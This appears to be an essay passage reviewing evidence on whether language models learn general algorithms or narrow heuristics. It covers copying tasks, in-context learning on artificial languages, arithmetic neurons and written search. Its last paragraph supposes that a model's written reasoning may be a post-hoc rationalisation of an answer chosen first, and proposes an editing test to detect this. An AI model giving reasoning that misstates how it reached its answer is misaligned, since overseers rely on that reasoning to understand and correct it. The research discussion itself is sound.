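In the simplest task, a model reads ten random tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again, and has to produce the target. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters did this correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. They cannot have memorised the sequences, so this is strong evidence of a general ability to match and copy, which an induction circuit would produce.

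The results on a related task are harder to reconcile with a general procedure. Each example shows four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position.

| Token to copy | Pythia-12B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Pythia-12B did no better on the second token than copying one of the four tokens at random, which would score 25 per cent, and only slightly better on the third. A general procedure that works out the position and copies from it should do about equally well on all four. The models seem instead to have separate ways of finding the start and the end of a list. A researcher who tested only the last position would have seen 90 per cent accuracy on entirely new sequences and might well have inferred that the model had learned the rule.

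Niu and colleagues also repeated the simple copying task with rarer tokens. They had no counts of how often each token occurred in training, so they used each token's index in the model's vocabulary, which is usually lower for common tokens. Accuracy was lower for rarer tokens, with a correlation of −0.76 for Pythia-12B. In that model, the largest Pythia, copying developed first for common tokens, and the gap narrowed with training but did not close.

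They conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but is not a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of its inputs. They are arguing against an earlier claim that induction heads copy a pattern whatever tokens it contains. Their conclusion holds for the model as a whole, but an intact copying circuit could still fail on rare tokens if the model had learned poor representations of them, just as a regression network could compute least squares correctly on inputs that its first layer had distorted. The uneven results for different list positions are better evidence against a general procedure, because those tests used common tokens.

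### A hundred examples of an artificial language

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested larger models on nine tasks from computer science, such as checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether a path visits every point of a graph once, or whether a series of moves solves a maze. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each made about 1.89 million predictions. The tasks used artificial alphabets so that knowledge of ordinary language would be of little help.

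Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words barely changed accuracy, and sometimes didn't change it at all. The models must therefore have been getting the task from the examples, though they may have recognised it rather than learned it from scratch. Invented symbols make it harder for a model to use memorised answers, but it could still recognise a textbook problem such as checking for an even number of zeros.

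Two comparisons are evidence against the models using a general learning algorithm. Average accuracy differed by as much as 31 per cent between closely related tasks, on which a general learner should do about equally well. Simple methods, including decision trees and nearest neighbours, also beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks. The models were fairly robust to changes in the order of the examples and the balance of labels. This robustness seems to conflict with the result for LLaMA-7B, but that model had only eight examples, and that study measured changes in its output probabilities rather than its accuracy.

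Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, and fell further as the two distributions moved apart. The paper concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one, because the models pick up statistical features of the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. It counts a task as learned only if the error stays low on any distribution of inputs. This is stricter than the usual theory, which tests a learner on the distribution that supplied its examples, and many ordinary learning algorithms would also fail the stricter test. Failure is therefore good evidence that the models did not find the rule that generated the labels, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing.

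These results may not carry over to the much stronger models released since. They also exclude reasoning models, because researchers cannot control the long chains of intermediate steps these models write out before answering.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The uneven results would make sense if language models rely on many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of such rules. They studied how several models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answer short arithmetic questions such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They used causal interventions to find the circuit responsible, then examined its individual neurons.

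Most of the important neurons followed simple heuristics. One might become active when the first number lies in a certain range, and another when the answer lies between 150 and 180. Each active neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model gives the answer with the most support. The researchers sorted the neurons by type of heuristic and found that the heuristics together accounted for most of the models' accuracy. When they switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular question, the model was more likely to get it wrong.

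Together, such rules can answer questions that the model has never seen. Suppose one set of rules uses only the last digits. If the first number ends in 6 and the second in 8, the answer to the subtraction ends in 8. Another set uses only rough sizes. If the first number is between 225 and 229 and the second is between 65 and 69, the answer is between 156 and 164. Neither rule alone gives the answer to 226 − 68, but together they give 158, the only number in that range that ends in 8.

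There are 500,500 subtractions of whole numbers below 1,000 with an answer of zero or more. If the size rules divide the numbers into blocks of five, 20,100 size rules and 100 last-digit rules are enough to answer them all. Most size rules apply to 25 subtractions, so a model could learn each one from a few examples and use it on the rest. It would then correctly answer hundreds of thousands of subtractions that were not in its training data. The heuristics in real models have wider, overlapping ranges, but they can narrow down the answer in the same way.

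This differs from both memorisation and the method taught in school, which subtracts digit by digit from right to left, borrowing where necessary. The school method works on numbers of any length, but the size rules above do not help with 12,226 − 68. Longer numbers would therefore be a useful test, although language models often split them into several tokens, which could itself cause errors.

There is no sharp line between a collection of heuristics and an algorithm. The modular-addition networks also combined several partial answers, and researchers called that an algorithm. With enough heuristics, one can describe almost any computation as a collection of them, so the description is informative only if it predicts something, such as which questions a model will get wrong after a researcher disables certain neurons. Whether we call its computation a collection of heuristics or an algorithm,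 the network searches no more than the modular-addition networks did.

### Search within one pass and search in writing

Most of these results concern what a model computes in one forward pass, which is one run through its layers that produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning can perform many more sequential steps than one pass allows, because each new token becomes input for the next pass.

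Some written reasoning has the form of a search. For example, a model may list three routes through a maze, add up the length of each and answer with the shortest. The text contains the options, the objective and the comparison. If we count the text as part of the system, this is closer to the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues than anything researchers have found inside a single pass of a language model.

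This does not show that the network's weights contain a search algorithm, because each step of the written search could come from narrow heuristics, such as one that writes "the next route is" after finishing a sum. The lack of a written search is also not evidence that a single pass through the network contains none. Written reasoning does not guarantee a robust method either. In de Wynter's experiments, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning were among the most sensitive to a change in the distribution of inputs. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, as in some of the systems that Rezaee reviewed, the computation that solves the problem takes place outside the network.

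The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer, since it could choose a route first and then produce a comparison that favours it. Researchers can test this by editing the text. If the model has written that the routes take 12, 9 and 15 steps, they can change the 9 to a 19 and let it continue. A model that chooses by comparing the written lengths should now pick the route with 12 steps. If it still picks the second route, either it detected the false figure or the written comparison did not determine its answer. Repeating the test with mazes in which the edited length is correct would help to distinguish these two explanations.
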